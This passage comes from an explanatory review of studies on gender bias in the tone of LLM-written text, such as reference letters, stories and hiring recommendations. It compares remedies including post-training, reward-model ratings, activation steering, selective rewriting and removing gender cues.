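Post-training also didn't create the surplus of women in this model. Even the base version wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues checked. The older OLMo 7B base model did the reverse. Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training put so many women into job stories, but this may be only part of the explanation.

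Gadhia and colleagues also collected stories written from prompts that stated the character's gender. Post-training made these stories less positive overall, but the drop was smaller for women, so the gap in women's favour grew. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to tracing how tone changes through training.

By contrast, Yahia and colleagues found that post-training barely changed models' preferences between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences. Chen and colleagues' job stories showed that both results can be true at once. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that, when the post-training data of different base models was swapped, the models' biases depended more on the base model than on the data added later. However, these were biases in reasoning, not gender stereotypes.

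The ratings used in post-training may add their own biases, because reward models learn from them which answers to score highly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models. On one test, 12 scored gender stereotypes higher than their opposites, and none did the reverse. On another, six leaned towards men, four leaned towards women, and six showed no clear lean. Two developers could therefore use similar methods and produce chatbots that favour different genders.

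Raters can reinforce a stereotype without holding it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer wording that a base model is already likely to produce, even when two answers are equally correct. If "warm" is the more likely word for a woman, such ratings would favour it. But the same paper finds that further training does not always make a model's output less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the loss of variety at each stage of post-training but could not identify whose perspectives disappeared.

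*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) alters a chosen share of hiring preferences, from none to all, to favour the stereotyped recommendation, and then trains reward models on the result. Doing the same with reference letters would show how much biased ratings affect wording.

### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of competence inside three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B). They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed sentences from novices and from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". They then subtracted the novice average from the expert average to get a direction for expertise.

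They then steered the models, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the activity while a model writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × expertise direction

Pushing a model towards "expert" made its answers to questions about work more complex, and pushing it towards "novice" made them simpler. The same direction also affected how often models recommended hiring, and the table shows each model's rate for a set of 111 résumés for an IT job.

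| Model | Pushed towards novice | Unchanged | Pushed towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction clearly influences the models, but its meaning is less certain in Llama, where rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones.

The evidence about gender is weak. Fuentes and Mueller state in their abstract that a user's gender affected the models' representation of expertise, but they report no significant gender differences in the caption to their main results. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by gender either. They warn that a bias inside a model could surface later, for example after further training, but they did not show this happening with gender, and they offer no method of removing such a bias.

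### Instructions and selective rewriting

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to be fair. Wan and Chang compared this with selective rewriting, in which their classifier finds the communal sentences in a finished text and the model rewrites them to sound more agentic. For example, the model replaced a review's description of a professor as "incredibly approachable" with praise for her "insightful feedback."

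The researchers tested both remedies on 96 prompts for each kind of text. The table converts their published variances into the approximate gap between women and men in the percentage of agentic sentences. These figures don't show which gender had the higher percentage.

| Model and text | No remedy | Instruction | Selective rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
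| GPT-3.5, professor reviews | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B, professor reviews | 0.2 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B, letters | 4.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, professor reviews | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, letters | 3.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The instruction narrowed the gap in three of the nine rows and widened it in six. Rewriting narrowed the gap in six rows, including letters for all three models, and widened it in three.

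Single rows are unreliable, though. Mistral's reviews had a gap of only 0.2 points in this sample but about four points in the full set of 600 prompts. Rewriting had an advantage in the comparison because the same classifier chose the sentences to rewrite and scored the results. The improvement might be smaller if a different classifier or a human reader scored them.

Rewriting changes men's texts too. After rewriting, about 63% of the sentences in Mistral's reviews of men were agentic, compared with 44% in the full set of original reviews. For women, the share rose from 40% to 59%, so the gap was still about four points.

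The method also requires extra processing and can distort the facts. One rewritten review credited a professor with "implementing effective teaching strategies", which the original had not mentioned. In a real reference letter, the writer would have to check every such addition. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that rewriting can introduce its own bias, and that deciding what to rewrite is a value judgement. Replacing "kind" with "decisive" assumes that kindness is the problem, but kindness is a relevant strength in a reference for a nurse.

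### Removing gender from letters

Another remedy is to hide the person's gender from whoever reads the letter. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tried this on 8,992 human-written letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme. They removed names and changed male words such as "he" and "father" to female ones in every letter, then trained programs to guess the applicant's gender from the edited text.

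The best program correctly identified whether a letter was for a man or a woman 63% of the time. Guessing "man" every time would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the letters were for men, though Alexander and colleagues call the program's result well above chance. The macro F1 score is a fairer measure because it gives women's and men's letters equal weight. The program scored 0.577, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing, so the remaining wording revealed gender only weakly.

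Words such as "delightful" and "wonderful" pointed towards women, while "leadership" pointed towards men. When the researchers also blanked out the most revealing words, the program's score fell to 0.55. The score of a program based on Llama 2 fell much further, to 0.408, but guessing "man" every time would give the same score, so the blanks may have stopped the program from learning anything useful.

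A program that removes gender labels from a recommendation letter can fail to remove the bias because it leaves the description unchanged. "She is delightful and keeps the team together" becomes "The applicant is delightful and keeps the team together", and the employer still learns nothing about her ability. Blanking out "delightful" as well would make the letter hard to read and could remove deserved praise. Alexander and colleagues suggest using such programs to alert reviewers to gendered language instead.

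It makes more sense to remove the gender cue before the model writes a letter. A manager could ask for a letter about "A. Mensah", leave out pronouns, and add them to the draft afterwards. Neutral labels removed the preference for women in Rozado's hiring test, so removing the cue might work for letters too, unless other details reveal the person's gender.

### Steering and further training

Steering could in principle reduce a bias as the model writes. *It's How You Ask* suggests using the direction that made a small Llama model hedge more, but did not test whether steering made responses to women's-style and men's-style requests more alike. As an alternative, it suggests that users have a model rephrase each request first. This uses extra tokens (the units of text that users often pay for), so people who write in the style associated with women would pay more.

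Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, and a direction may affect more than the trait it is named for. The expertise direction changed both how difficult answers were and how many people were hired, so a developer who used it to help women could make answers harder to read.

Further training doesn't need any intervention while the model writes, but it can overcorrect. In Thaler and colleagues' tests, post-training turned OLMo 7B's shortage of women into a surplus in most jobs. The final model was on average as far from an even split as the original training text, but mostly in the other direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that further training can correct both too little and too much variety, but it targeted variety in general, not gender.

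Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies have to start in pre-training, but their own results show that this is difficult. Removing Reddit from the training data improved the gender scores but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Developers would also have to train a new model to check each change, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

### When women disappear

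A remedy can also reduce how often women appear by making the text gender-neutral, as Finkley and colleagues suspect happened in the animal stories. One reward model in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* preferred gender-neutral language so strongly that this preference overrode the context of the job. A chatbot trained with that reward model could score well for balance while seldom mentioning women.

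Che and colleagues propose avoiding this in diffusion models by choosing the main character's gender before the model writes the rest of the story. Their method came within 1.4 points of an even split between women and men, made the text more fluent, and added about 2% to the computation. Prompting for more balance tended to produce stories in which the character's gender was remarked on as unusual. The method controls only who appears, so the model could still portray a woman as the warm assistant of a brilliant man.

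### Do improvements carry over to other tasks?

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a result on one task or test will hold on another. In Wan and Chang's test, the same instruction narrowed GPT-3.5's gender gap in letters but widened it in biographies and reviews. In the study of reward models, six models showed no clear lean on one gender test, but three of them significantly preferred gender stereotypes on the other.

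*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) gave models the same instructions for two kinds of programming. With a general instruction to be fair, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias score of 49.1 for simple if-then rules and 85.7 for machine-learning programs. A more specific instruction reduced the scores to 42.1 and 57.1, but the score for machine-learning programs was still higher. These scores combine several personal characteristics, so the scores for gender alone could differ.

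A proper test of a remedy for gender bias in tone would be to develop it on reference letters and then try it, unchanged, on feedback, salary advice and stories. None of the studies covered here did this.

### What developers' tests can miss

Several standard bias tests measure a model's choices rather than its tone. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which Yahia and colleagues used, compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions. A model could score very well on all three and still write a warmer and less impressive letter for Anna than for Daniel.

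OpenAI's study of users' names measured tone separately from harmful stereotypes. But it varied only the user's name, so it would not have detected a difference between letters that the same manager requested about Anna and Daniel.
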